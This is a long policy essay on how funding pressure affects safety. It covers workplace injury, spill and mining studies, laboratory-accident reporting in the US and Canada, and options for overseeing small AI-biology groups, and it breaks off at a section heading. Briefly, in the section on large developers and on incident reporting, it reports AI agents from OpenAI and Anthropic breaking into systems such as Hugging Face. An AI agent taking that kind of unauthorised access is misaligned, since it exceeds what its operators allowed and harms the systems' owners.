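Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, express the argument as a small model. A company spends an amount M on prevention, which lowers the probability of an accident, P(M), though each extra dollar lowers it by less. An accident would cost the company S. The company needs I dollars for all its investments but has only W of its own, so it must raise the rest from outsiders at an extra cost C, which climbs more steeply the more it raises. It does best to keep spending on prevention until

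−P′(M) × S = 1 + C′(I − W)

The left side is the expected loss that one more dollar of prevention avoids. The right side is what that dollar costs, including the premium on outside money. When the company's own cash W falls, the premium rises, and some precautions stop being worthwhile.

Suppose an accident would cost a company $10 million, and $50,000 of maintenance would reduce its probability by 0.6 percentage points. The maintenance would save $60,000 on average, so it is worth paying for if the company has spare cash. If the company had to raise the money from outside at a 30% premium, the maintenance would cost $65,000, which is more than it saves.

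The model also implies that a company with limited funds and excellent prospects will neglect safety, because growth competes for the same money. S includes only the company's own losses, so harm to neighbours doesn't affect its decision if they cannot recover their losses from the company.

### Why a poor organisation might have fewer accidents

A factory with few orders runs fewer machines for fewer hours, so fewer people get hurt. Dividing accidents by hours worked corrects for this, but work may also become safer per hour when nobody is rushing. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a rise in the price of a company's product can push safety in either direction. The company can more easily afford safety equipment, but an hour of training costs it more in lost sales, and it has a reason to work faster and in riskier places. Which effect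 is larger depends on the industry.

Theory is also unclear about whether debt makes companies less safe. Golbe and Filer, in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, explain that owners close to bankruptcy may take more risks with safety, because the lenders will bear much of the loss if an accident ruins the company. But bankruptcy is expensive for the owners too, so heavy debt could make managers more careful, and lenders may watch them more closely.

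### Injuries at American workplaces

Cohn and Wardlaw used injury records that employers must keep by law and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects in an annual survey. They matched these records to the accounts of 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009, which gave them 43,721 yearly observations from 25,380 workplaces. The average was about four injuries a year per hundred employees.

In a simple comparison, companies with less cash and more debt had higher injury rates. This is weak evidence of cause, because companies also differ in other ways, such as the kind of work they do. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore compared each workplace with itself in other years, while allowing for trends in its industry and state. Only the link with debt remained. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries the next year were 5.6% higher, and injuries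 that led to at least a day off work were 6.5% higher.

A company's future debt did not predict its injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. But Cohn and Wardlaw call this part of their evidence "far from conclusive" and warn against treating it as strong support for the claim that debt causes injuries. A company whose management was getting worse might both borrow more and have more injuries.

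They then looked for events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and companies brought back $312 billion. In late 2007 credit markets froze, so a company with large debts due in 2008 had to find the money itself instead of borrowing again. Between 2002 and 2009 the oil price rose from about $25 a barrel to over $130, then fell to the $40s. This changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses, such as chemical plants, without directly changing the work there.

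For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw paired the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how their injury rates changed.

| Event | Effect on cash | Change in injury rate, for one standard deviation of cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday | More cash for companies with foreign profits | 8.7% lower | These companies may differ in ways the data don't show |
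| Financial crisis | Less cash for companies with large debts due | 11.9% higher | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes | More cash for oil companies' other businesses when the price rose | 8.4% lower for more cash | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 companies |

The effects Cohn and Wardlaw observed were smaller than these percentages suggest. One standard deviation of cash flow is about 15% of a company's assets, and they estimate that the tax holiday and the crisis each changed cash by about 30% of a standard deviation. Injury rates therefore moved by roughly 2% to 4%.

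Cohn and Wardlaw were least confident in the crisis result, because the affected and unaffected workplaces were poorly matched. When they rematched the workplaces on one characteristic at a time, the effect always had the same sign and was statistically significant in all but one case. For injuries that led to a missed day of work, only about half of the estimates from the three events were significant.

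None of the three events would be convincing evidence alone. But whether one event affected a company is almost unrelated to whether the others did, so the three work as separate tests, and all of them show an effect in the same direction. An alternative explanation would have to produce the same pattern three times by coincidence. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure, though its size still seems uncertain.

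### Pressure from lenders and investors

Many loan contracts contain covenants, promises such as keeping the company's net worth above a stated figure. If the company breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment and use that threat to make the company cut costs. Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, studied what happened after such breaches at 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017.

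The study used a regression discontinuity design, which relies on the covenant's sharp limit. A company just below the limit is much like one just above it, but only the company below has given its lender this power. Researchers study exams the same way, comparing students who failed by one mark with students who passed by one. If accidents jump at the limit, the lender's new power is a more likely cause than a general difference between weak and strong companies.

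Chatterjee and colleagues found 22% more accidents in the year after a company broke a debt covenant, and 25% more among companies within 20% of their covenant limit. They also report an 83% rise in penalties, but that figure is hard to reconcile with its coefficient, which is on a logarithmic scale and would normally mean a rise of about 15%.

Chatterjee and colleagues count enforcement actions by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, as accidents. Inspectors often come because a worker has complained, and workers may complain more after layoffs even if the machines are no more dangerous. To check for this, the researchers used an OSHA survey of injuries at larger, high-hazard workplaces, and found that injury rates at these workplaces were also higher after a broken covenant.

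The effect was statistically significant at companies without a credit rating and at heavily indebted ones, but not at companies with a rating, at those with low debt, or where unions were strongest. These contrasts fit the idea that funding pressure is the cause, though some are weaker than they appear. For example, the estimate was 0.023 for companies without a rating and 0.015 for those with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

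Pressure to please investors can evidently lead even profitable companies to neglect safety. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel examined 14 years of OSHA data and found higher injury rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts, according to EHS Today's *Financial Goals Directly Impact Employee Safety* (2017). These companies had raised workloads and cut discretionary spending to reach the target. The link was weaker where unions were strong and where injury claims had more effect on a company's insurance premiums.

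### Harm to people outside the company

Injuries to employees are a poor comparison for most AI risks, which mainly threaten people outside the organisation. Spills of oil and other hazardous materials are a closer comparison, and Cohn and Deryugina studied those in the United States from 1990 to 2012. When a company's cash flow rose by one standard deviation, it had about 2% fewer spills that year and about 3% fewer the next.

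The timing of the spills fits the theory. Spills from operator error followed the same year's cash flow more closely, while spills from equipment failure followed the previous year's. Cohn and Deryugina suggest that this is because overworked or poorly trained staff make mistakes quickly, while neglected equipment takes time to break. They also found some evidence that spills were more sensitive to cash flow at smaller and more indebted companies.

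The results for the tax holiday and the financial crisis were again in the expected direction, and most of the change in spills came two or three years later. The estimated effects were larger than in the yearly comparison but much less precise, and several were not statistically significant.

Sales growth mattered almost as much as cash. A one-standard-deviation rise in sales growth was associated with 1.6% more spills. The model predicts this for a company that has more opportunities than money, which suggests that the risk is not limited to struggling companies.

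*Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, a study of financial distress and pollution from wells, reports that the probability of pollution peaks just before a company files for bankruptcy protection and then drops sharply. Filing gives the company relief from its creditors, so the threat of collapse may lead to more pollution than a shortage of cash does.

### When good times are more dangerous

Other research finds that workplace injuries rise in economic booms, when most companies have plenty of cash. Charles and colleagues explain how both findings can be true, using data on American metal mines and three decades of world prices for 16 metals. A single mine has almost no influence on the world price of copper or gold, so price changes work much like an experiment.

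When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, total working hours rose by 0.33% the next quarter and injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. A 20% price rise would mean about 3% more injuries for the same amount of work. Inspectors also found more safety violations, including ones they attributed to serious negligence by the operator. New workers accounted for part of the increase in injuries, but injuries also rose among people who had been at the mine for more than six months.

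Charles and colleagues separated the effect of extra cash from the temptation to produce more by studying companies that own several mines. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a higher silver price gives it more money to spend at the gold mine without making gold more valuable. Injuries at a mine fell by 0.021% for each 1% rise in the price of the minerals from the company's other mines. Extra cash made mines safer, but the effect was much smaller than the harm from a rise in the price of a mine's own mineral.

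A rise in the price of a mine's own output also did about twice as much harm at companies with several mines as at companies with only one (0.164% compared with 0.074%). A single mine that is short of cash probably spends part of the extra money on overdue repairs, which offsets some of the danger from faster work, while a mine with a rich parent company has fewer repairs to catch up on.

Making a coal mine safer can reduce its output. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied mines in states where another mine had recently had a disaster. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates at these mines were 18% to 80% lower and productivity was 11% lower. The estimate for accidents is very wide, but a manager who expects to lose a tenth of the mine's output has a strong reason to resist extra precautions when prices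 are high.

### Airlines, factories, reactors and hospitals

Older studies of transport have mixed results. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that airlines with lower profit margins had more accidents, most clearly among small airlines. In 1986, Devra Golbe had found little statistical relationship between airline profits and safety, although her 1983 study of railways suggested that companies in financial difficulty had worse safety records. Wayne Talley and Philip Bossert found that airlines' profits affected their maintenance spending, but that this spending had no significant relationship with accidents. Georges Dionne and colleagues found in 1997 that debt was related to accidents only for airlines that owed more than they owned.

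The disagreement is not very surprising. Airline accidents are rare, so a few crashes can determine a study's result, and a modest effect is easy to miss. Regulators also require every airline to do a minimum amount of maintenance, which limits how much an airline short of money can cut.

Golbe and Filer analysed 5,492 OSHA inspections at 793 factories between 1972 and 1987. Factories of companies with higher profit margins had fewer serious violations, as the theory predicts. But among companies with low margins, those with more debt had fewer violations, the opposite of what Cohn and Wardlaw later found for injuries. Golbe and Filer found this only after adjusting for lasting differences between factories. Without that adjustment, more debt went with more violations at profitable companies. They suggest that indebted companies may prefer safety measures that an outsider can check, such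 as machine guards, to less visible ones, such as slower work. A factory could then pass more inspections without becoming safer.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates fell after buyouts of listed American companies and stayed lower. Private equity firms usually borrow heavily to buy a company, so injuries should have risen if debt is what matters. The drop was between 11% and 15%, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, which is larger than the rise Cohn and Wardlaw had linked to a big increase in debt. In the Netherlands, *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health* followed 56,000 employees and found no evidence that buyouts harmed their health. But new owners change much besides debt, including the managers, and a company that no longer reports to the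 stock market has no analysts' forecasts to meet.

In American hospitals, by contrast, safety deteriorated after private equity firms bought them, according to a study by Zirui Song and colleagues covering 2009 to 2019, reported in HealthExec's *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off*. The researchers suspected that staff shortages were the cause. Mortality was slightly lower at these hospitals, perhaps because they admitted younger patients and transferred more people elsewhere. Owners may bear less of the cost when a patient is harmed than when a factory worker is, because patients are not on the payroll.

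In 1989, Jonathan Feinstein found no evidence that a company's financial strength affected safety at its nuclear power plants. In 2014, Catherine Hausman found that nuclear plant safety improved after American states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold plants to new owners. A reactor earns nothing while a fault keeps it shut down, so the profit motive may favour careful maintenance in this industry. Nuclear plants also face a kind of inspection that no small AI group has faced.

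### Do unsafe organisations survive longer?

Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, studied more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that accidents did not drive careless organisations out of the market. Organisations whose workers had claimed for disabling injuries survived up to 56% longer than those with no claims, according to Rosbach, in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*.

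The link between injury claims and longer survival could arise partly because an organisation that lasts longer has more years in which someone can get hurt. Having no claims is also an imperfect sign of good safety, because a small office may have none through luck. The researchers could not tell from the data why organisations with claims lasted longer, but their interpretation is that preventing every injury costs an organisation more than paying for the injuries that occur.

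The pattern was strongest among large, old organisations. Those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and expensive claims were more likely to make small, young or fast-growing ones close sooner. A small organisation therefore has more reason than a large one to avoid serious accidents, but probably less money to do so.

### What carries over to AI developers

Few of the companies in these studies resemble a small AI group. The median company in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had assets of $4.3 billion, and every workplace had at least ten employees. Golbe and Filer advise "considerable caution" in applying their results to smaller firms. The studies of spills and of airlines contain some hints that safety is more sensitive to money at smaller companies, but even a small airline is far bigger than a university team of five.

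The better studies also measure what happens when a company with a safety programme loses money, by comparing a workplace with itself in a richer year. They can't show how much difference it makes when a group, such as a three-person start-up, has always been too poor to test its model for dangerous capabilities. So the studies don't tell us whether small AI groups are more dangerous than large ones, but they do suggest that a group which already takes precautions is likely to drop some of them when its funding runs short.

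Controlled access is probably the precaution most at risk. A team that offers a biological model through its own website has to pay for computers and for someone to check who is using it. When the grant ends, the cheapest way to keep the model available is to publish the weights. That saves money immediately, while any harm would come later and mostly to other people. I know of no documented case, but the theory predicts this kind of decision. Unlike postponed maintenance, publishing the weights can't be put right when the next grant arrives.

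More money would improve safety less at AI groups than at factories, because the people at risk are mostly strangers rather than employees. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000, partly because workers expect higher pay for dangerous jobs. An AI developer doesn't have to pay strangers more for putting them at risk. A start-up with $500,000 that causes $1 billion of damage can lose only $500,000, so its own loss (S in Cohn and Deryugina's model) is tiny compared with the harm. Even with plenty of cash, it would have little financial reason to spend much on prevention. Some founders will care about strangers anyway, whatever their company's finances.

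Poor organisations may be safer because they do less, but this applies only partly to small AI groups. Lack of money stops a small group from training a frontier model and limits how many experiments it can run. But unlike a factory without orders, which stands idle, a programmer without funding can still modify a downloaded model at home. A group that does little work can also cause a lot of harm, since people can copy one carelessly published model any number of times.

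Large developers are more like a mine owned by a rich company when metal prices are high. They can afford safety staff, but a month of extra testing may lose them customers or a lead over a competitor. The results on mines, sales growth and profit forecasts all suggest that such pressure can cause accidents at organisations with plenty of money. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI could pay for almost any precaution it wanted, but this doesn't prove that competition was the cause. If the mining results apply to AI, the risk of accidents at large developers will rise when demand for their models rises, however much cash they have.

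## Do small laboratories have more accidents, and who counts them?

Economists could calculate incident rates for factories and mines because employers recorded both the accidents and the amount of work. Most published records of laboratory accidents contain only the accidents, and they often omit small laboratories. If the records listed ten infections at universities and one at start-ups, readers could not tell which were safer without knowing how many people worked in each.

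Peng, Bilal and Iqbal (2018), in *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections*, point out that early surveys of infections lacked a denominator, so nobody could calculate the risk to staff. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes every earlier list of such events as incomplete, partly because the lists rely on laboratories to report themselves.

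### What the American records cover

*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, the broadest recent review, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, found 250 reports covering 712 infections worldwide between 2000 and 2024. Research laboratories accounted for 276 of the infections. No law requires anyone to publish such a report, so the review includes only infections that somebody chose to write about.

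The total comes to about 28 infections a year worldwide, which is implausibly low. Jacobson, Orlob and Clayton (1985), in *Infections acquired in clinical laboratories in Utah*, asked the supervisors of 1,191 laboratory workers about infections between 1978 and 1982, and estimated 3 a year per 1,000 employees. At that rate, there would be 28 infections a year among fewer than 10,000 workers. Laboratories have become safer since then, but the review probably still missed most infections.

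The Federal Select Agent Program has much stronger reporting, because even unregistered laboratories must report losing or releasing a listed agent. In 2024 it received nine reports of losses, none of thefts and 273 of releases, which include any exposure of a worker. None of the releases made anyone ill.

Registered organisations sent 83 of the release reports, or about 36 per 100 registered organisations. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories. Many of these were probably hospital or diagnostic laboratories that tested a patient's sample on an open bench before discovering what was in it. Calculating a rate for unregistered laboratories would require knowing how many might receive such a sample. The programme's annual report also doesn't break down the releases by laboratory size or type.

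In 2018 the programme had received 193 reports of releases, 66 of them from registered organisations, according to a government document quoted in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses, violations at US labs*. The number therefore rose by 41% in six years. Laboratories may have had more accidents or become better at reporting them.

The programme reports that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since it began in 2003. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that an American researcher died of plague in 2009 after an exposure at work. The programme's count excludes this death because the researcher was working with a weakened strain that the programme exempts.

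NIH releases the incident reports it receives to people who request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, obtained the reports in *NIH Lab Incident Reports* (2022) this way. Adding them up is slow work because the first batch ran to 1,184 pages. One report concerns a project that the Mayo Clinic had funded itself, which the NIH rules also cover. The form covers funding, committee approval and biosafety level, but not how many people worked in the laboratory.

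Institutions can currently keep their incident records in any format. NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would require a standard template, which would make the reports much easier to count, but a start-up without NIH funding would still send none.

### Canada counts licences as well as accidents

Canada comes closest to publishing a real accident rate. Any facility that works with organisms in risk group 2 or above (those that pose at least a moderate risk to an individual) needs a federal licence and must report exposures without delay. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures and 1,052 active licences that year, or 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences.

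The Canadian data also allow a comparison between sectors. The table gives the average yearly rate for 2016–2023 and the number of people affected from 2016 to 2024. The number of people affected comes from the 2026 study.

| Sector | Exposures per 1,000 licences | People affected | People with a suspected or confirmed infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health (government) | 165.3 | 124 | 4 |
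| Veterinary (government) | 123.7 | 24 | 3 |
| Academic | 106.9 | 193 | 13 |
| Hospital | 106.5 | 596 | 11 |
| Private industry | 11.5 | 100 | 4 |

Academic facilities had about nine times as many exposures per licence as private ones. In 2023 alone, the ratio was about 20, with 32 exposures across 216 academic licences and 4 across 533 private ones, according to Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*.

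A licence is a poor measure of activity because it might cover two people in a small company or hundreds at a university. If the average academic licence covers nine times as many people as the average private one, the risk per person is the same. The Canadian system doesn't collect working hours or the size of the workforce, so we can't tell from its data whether universities are more dangerous. We also can't learn much about small laboratories from this comparison, because private industry includes large drug companies.

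Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of only 38 per 1,000 licences, so the Canadian rate rose by more than three-quarters in two years. Laboratories were returning to normal work after the pandemic, but the government had also been running webinars and courses on how to report. In 2023 an on-site inspection found exposures that a facility should have reported as far back as 2016.

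Canada has a category for do-it-yourself biology, which covers people who conduct their own experiments outside an institution. Nobody in this category seems to have been affected between 2016 and 2024, since the other sectors account for all 1,058 people affected. But hobbyists who work only with harmless organisms don't need a licence, and the annual analysis leaves out incidents at unlicensed laboratories. The figures would therefore not include a hobbyist who illegally kept a dangerous organism at home and caught it.

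### Comparisons of universities with companies, and small with large

A widely repeated figure holds that researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. *Just how safe is working in a laboratory?* (Evans) traces it to a 2013 letter in which executives from Dow, DuPont and Corning cited federal injury statistics. *A very good point by Jyllian Kemsley* (Chemjobber, 2013) reports that Kemsley, a journalist, checked with the letter's writers and found that the academic figure covered whole institutions, including jobs such as groundskeeping. The 11-fold figure therefore doesn't compare academic laboratories with industrial ones. An older claim of 10 to 100 times has even weaker support. In *Source of the OSHA statement* (Owens, 2016), a message to a chemical safety mailing list, the person behind the claim describes it as an estimate that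 doesn't rest on a single data set.

University laboratories could still be more dangerous than industrial ones, and there is good evidence that they underreport accidents. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* cites a survey of 2,400 scientists in which 15%, or about 360 people, had suffered at least one laboratory injury. Between 25% and 38% of those involved in an accident had not told the head of their laboratory. The US Chemical Safety Board recorded only 120 incidents in academic research laboratories over 17 years. The gap is large, though the two figures measure different things.

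In the Utah study, half of the laboratories with more than 25 employees reported an infection, but only 12% of the smaller ones did. The difference is weak evidence about safety, because a laboratory with more people has more chances of an infection. At 3 infections a year per 1,000 employees, a laboratory with 46 people would have about a 50% chance of at least one infection in five years, and a laboratory with 9 people would have about a 13% chance. The same risk per person could therefore produce almost exactly the pattern that Jacobson and colleagues found.

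### What a record without accidents proves

Small laboratories often point out that they have never had a serious accident. Statistics can show how much reassurance this gives. Suppose each laboratory has the same yearly probability p of an accident, and that accidents are independent. The chance of seeing none in n laboratory-years is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. If p were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be below about 5%, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate.

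If all 64 community laboratories in DIYbio.org's database operated for four years without an accident, they would accumulate about 250 laboratory-years, and the 95% upper bound on their accident rate would be 3/250, or 1.2% a year. That is well below the Canadian average of about 5.5 exposures a year per 100 licences, so such a record, if complete, would be some evidence that these laboratories have a low accident rate.

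If only a fraction q of accidents is reported, the bound becomes 3/(qn). It doubles to 2.4% if half of accidents are reported, and rises to 12% if one in ten is, slightly above the average for Canadian academic facilities. Community laboratories have no general duty to report accidents, so q could easily be as low as one in ten.

A clean record is also much weaker evidence about disasters than about minor accidents. The 64 laboratories would need about 470 years without a serious outbreak to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one laboratory in 10,000 causes one each year. Judging the risk of rare disasters therefore requires other evidence, such as which organisms a laboratory keeps and how it contains them.

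### GovAI's case for more attention to biosafety

Governments might need to worry about small laboratories even if they are no more accident-prone than others. In August 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman. The report argues that the debate about AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents.

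Sudarshan and Hersman start from the long record of laboratory accidents in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. They argue that AI makes advanced biological work easier and attracts more people to it, so the total number of accidents may rise. AI may also decentralise the work, adding to the number of what they call "gray zone" actors. These are under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers, with harmless or unclear intentions, who handle dangerous materials at the edge of normal safety rules or outside them.

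An example with invented numbers shows how the total number of accidents could rise. Suppose a country has 1,000 established laboratories and 100 under-resourced ones, and AI increases the number of under-resourced laboratories tenfold. Established laboratories each have a 5% chance of an accident per year, close to the Canadian average. They report 80% of their accidents, while under-resourced laboratories report 10%.

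| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, if both groups have a 5% rate | 55 | 100 |
| Accidents, if under-resourced laboratories have a 10% rate | 60 | 150 |
| Accidents reported in the second case | 41 | 50 |

Accidents nearly double in the first case and rise by 150% in the second, even though no laboratory becomes more dangerous in either. Reports rise by only 22% in the second case, so a government that relied on them would miss most of the increase in accidents. The under-resourced laboratories would have to cut their accident rate by 90% to offset a tenfold increase in their number.

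The calculation assumes that the number of established laboratories and the amount of work each one does stay the same, and that all accidents matter equally. AI could change any of these. It might catch mistakes in a protocol, or a robot might take over needle work from a tired student. AI might also lead beginners to try experiments that they can't contain, which would make each accident worse. The tenfold increase is the weakest assumption, since language models from mid-2025 gave laboratory novices no significant help in the randomised trial.

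GovAI's argument is therefore more convincing about the direction of the risk than about its size. The available data can't show that small laboratories are careless, but the argument doesn't require this. It does depend on newcomers working with organisms that can hurt people, which most hobbyists so far have not done.

### Incidents involving AI developers

AI has no equivalent of Canada's licence count. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news stories that people submit. Its basic record names the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and those it harmed, but has no field for the developer's staff, revenue or budget. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also works from news reports. Journalists are far more likely to write about a failure at OpenAI than the same failure at a five-person company, so both collections probably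 overstate large developers' share of incidents.

A researcher could look up the size of each developer and count the incidents in each size category. Calculating a rate would also require a measure of activity, such as the number of models trained or the hours that agents ran, and small groups rarely publish either. Researchers who wanted to compare incident rates by size or budget would have to collect most of this data themselves.

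The 3/n rule shows that comparing raw counts can prove little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large company runs its agents for 10 million hours and discloses four break-ins, while small groups run theirs for 10,000 hours in total and disclose none. The large company's rate is 4 in 10 million hours. Even if the small groups would have reported every break-in, the upper bound on their rate is 3 in 10,000 hours, which is 750 times the large company's rate.

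Accidents at small groups are probably less likely to be reported than those at large labs. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their agents' break-ins and published accounts of them, whereas outsiders drew attention to the problems with the New York University ransomware, the Zurich experiment and OpenClaw. State incident reports won't correct this imbalance, because only frontier developers have to file them.

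Open weights create a further gap. If a criminal uses a model that a university team published, the harm happens far from the team, and investigators may never learn which model the criminal used. The team's own record would not show the harm, however many people it affected.

GovAI recommends a central registry of incidents and near misses in work that combines AI and biology, building on existing systems such as the Select Agent Program but with broader participation. The 190 reports from unregistered laboratories in 2024 suggest that a registry can collect reports from organisations the regulator doesn't already know. But those laboratories had a legal duty to report and, in many cases, trained staff who knew about it. Recording the size of each reporter's group would show which groups report accidents, but nobody could calculate a rate without also collecting figures from groups that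 had no accidents.

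## What oversight could reach small groups, and at what cost?

Better accident records would help governments see where small groups go wrong, but they would not stop a team from publishing a dangerous model. To prevent that, a government could base legal duties on something other than a developer's size, or work through the funders and suppliers that small groups depend on. It could also pay for some of the safety work.

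### Triggers other than size

The most direct approach is to regulate models that can do something dangerous, whoever built them. Rivera (2025) recommends this for biological AI in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research organisation. Rivera wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work out with biologists and developers which abilities should count as dangerous. Candidates include inferring from a virus's genome how easily the virus spreads, and designing genomes for new viruses that can reproduce. A private developer whose model might have such an ability would have to report to the Commerce Department and let CAISI test the model before release.

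A lower compute threshold for biology would be simpler, but the one in President Biden's order, 10^23 FLOP, was a poor guide to the risks of two well-known models. According to Rivera, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP to train and so exceeded the threshold. RFdiffusion, a university group's model that designs new proteins, took 2.14 × 10^20, about 1/470 of the threshold, although Rivera thinks that designing proteins could create more hazards than predicting their shapes.

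A threshold of 10^20 FLOP would cover RFdiffusion, but one A100 chip running at its rated speed would pass it in under four days. The threshold would cover many biologists with harmless models and still miss some capable models. On ProteinGym, a public set of tests for predicting the effects of mutations, a tiny model called GEMME ranked tenth of 72, ahead of some much larger protein language models. A very low threshold makes sense only if developers who cross it have to do no more than fill in a short form.

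A capability trigger is circular, because someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the trigger applies. If the law requires tests only for dangerous models, a developer can say it has no reason to think its model is dangerous. Requiring tests for every model brings back the waste that Transformer warned about. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), adds that such a trigger rewards developers for not looking for dangerous capabilities. This incentive would be stronger for a small group than for a large one, since the group would have to pay for the test and would lose even more money if the result was bad.

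Good tests for biological models hardly exist yet. According to Rivera, the usual measures compare a model's predictions with experimental results, which shows how accurate the model is but not how much it would help someone cause harm. Biological tools also produce such different outputs that one set of tests would not suit them all.

Regulators could partly avoid having to test every model to learn which ones need testing. They could start with questions that a team can answer without a test, such as whether it trained the model on viruses that infect people, and test only the projects with worrying answers. Epoch AI's database implies about 600 new biological models a year. Suppose a full evaluation costs $200,000, and a questionnaire takes ten hours of staff time at $100 an hour. Testing every model would cost $120 million a year. Giving every team the questionnaire and testing 5% of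 the models would cost $6.6 million. The saving depends on teams answering honestly and on the questions identifying the models that need testing. The law could encourage honesty by punishing teams for hiding dangerous results, but not for finding them.

Officials could also designate particular models, as the European Commission already can with general-purpose ones. A small group would then have no duties until officials notified it that its model had been designated. The Global Risk Index shows that experts can draw up a list of candidates from published descriptions, and FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 50 experts, lists a rapid evaluation service for AI and biology among its policy options. But officials will usually learn about an academic model when the team publishes it, and if the weights come out on the same day,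 designation can affect only later versions. Designation would therefore work much better alongside a duty to notify the government before release.

### The case for regulating only large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would deliberately exempt small groups from frontier regulation. They argue that the law should cover companies based on how much they spend, with $1 billion a year on AI research and development as an illustrative threshold. A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often. Some serious risks also come from the company rather than from any one model, such as a spy stealing an unpublished algorithm or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

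Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. But a bank's bad decisions can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

Unlike the revenue test in the American state laws, a spending trigger would count Safe Superintelligence as large once it spent enough, but it would not cover a university's virus model. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't consider how to regulate narrow systems. They concede that their approach may not be adequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and write that for this case "we do not have any very good answer". If only a manageable number of firms built such models, a separate rule could cover those firms. If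 too many firms did, they see strict limits on owning and using powerful models as a threat to personal liberty, and prefer heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

Their best argument against extending the law to small groups is that government has few AI experts and should not spread them thinly. An official who reads 600 questionnaires a year has less time to oversee OpenAI. This is a good reason not to make a frontier regulator oversee small groups, but a weaker objection to checks that funders, data archives or DNA companies would carry out with their own staff.

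### Funders, computing providers and hosting sites

Research funders can enforce rules most easily because they can stop paying. Rivera proposes that the White House define a narrow category of computer-based pathogen research. A federally funded team in that category would need its institution's review before receiving the money, a risk-reduction plan that covers cybersecurity, and a test for dangerous abilities before release. Rivera meant to add these requirements to the 2024 policy on dangerous research. The policy that replaced it in July 2026 exempts most purely computational work, so the government would first have to narrow that exemption.

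Private funders can set conditions too. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is building checks on users, data and models into its own AI platform. For a harmless project, a funder's condition might add a few hours of work to an application that the team had to write anyway. Such conditions would not affect a start-up funded by venture capital or a programmer paying for everything out of a salary.

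Companies that rent out computing power can spot a huge training run, but most dangerous work by small groups would look ordinary to them. Training RFdiffusion, for example, would take about eight days on one A100 running at its rated speed, which is similar to many ordinary jobs. A provider could ask customers what they are training but would have little way to check the answer. Public programmes that give away computing time are better placed to oversee projects because they can review them as a funder would. The largest American example is the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation leads with 12 other federal agencies and 26 outside partners. Neither kind of oversight would reach someone using a gaming card at home.

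Checks by model-hosting sites would reach more of these people, including hobbyists with no grant. Hugging Face already lets developers require users to request access before they download a model. A site could require this for models trained on human viruses, and ask every developer a few questions at upload, which would take almost no effort to answer. A government would have only a few large sites to supervise. But an approved user can pass the weights on, as someone did with LLaMA, and a developer whom one site rejects can post the file elsewhere. These checks would therefore mostly help with people who publish carelessly and would cooperate if asked.

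### Sensitive datasets

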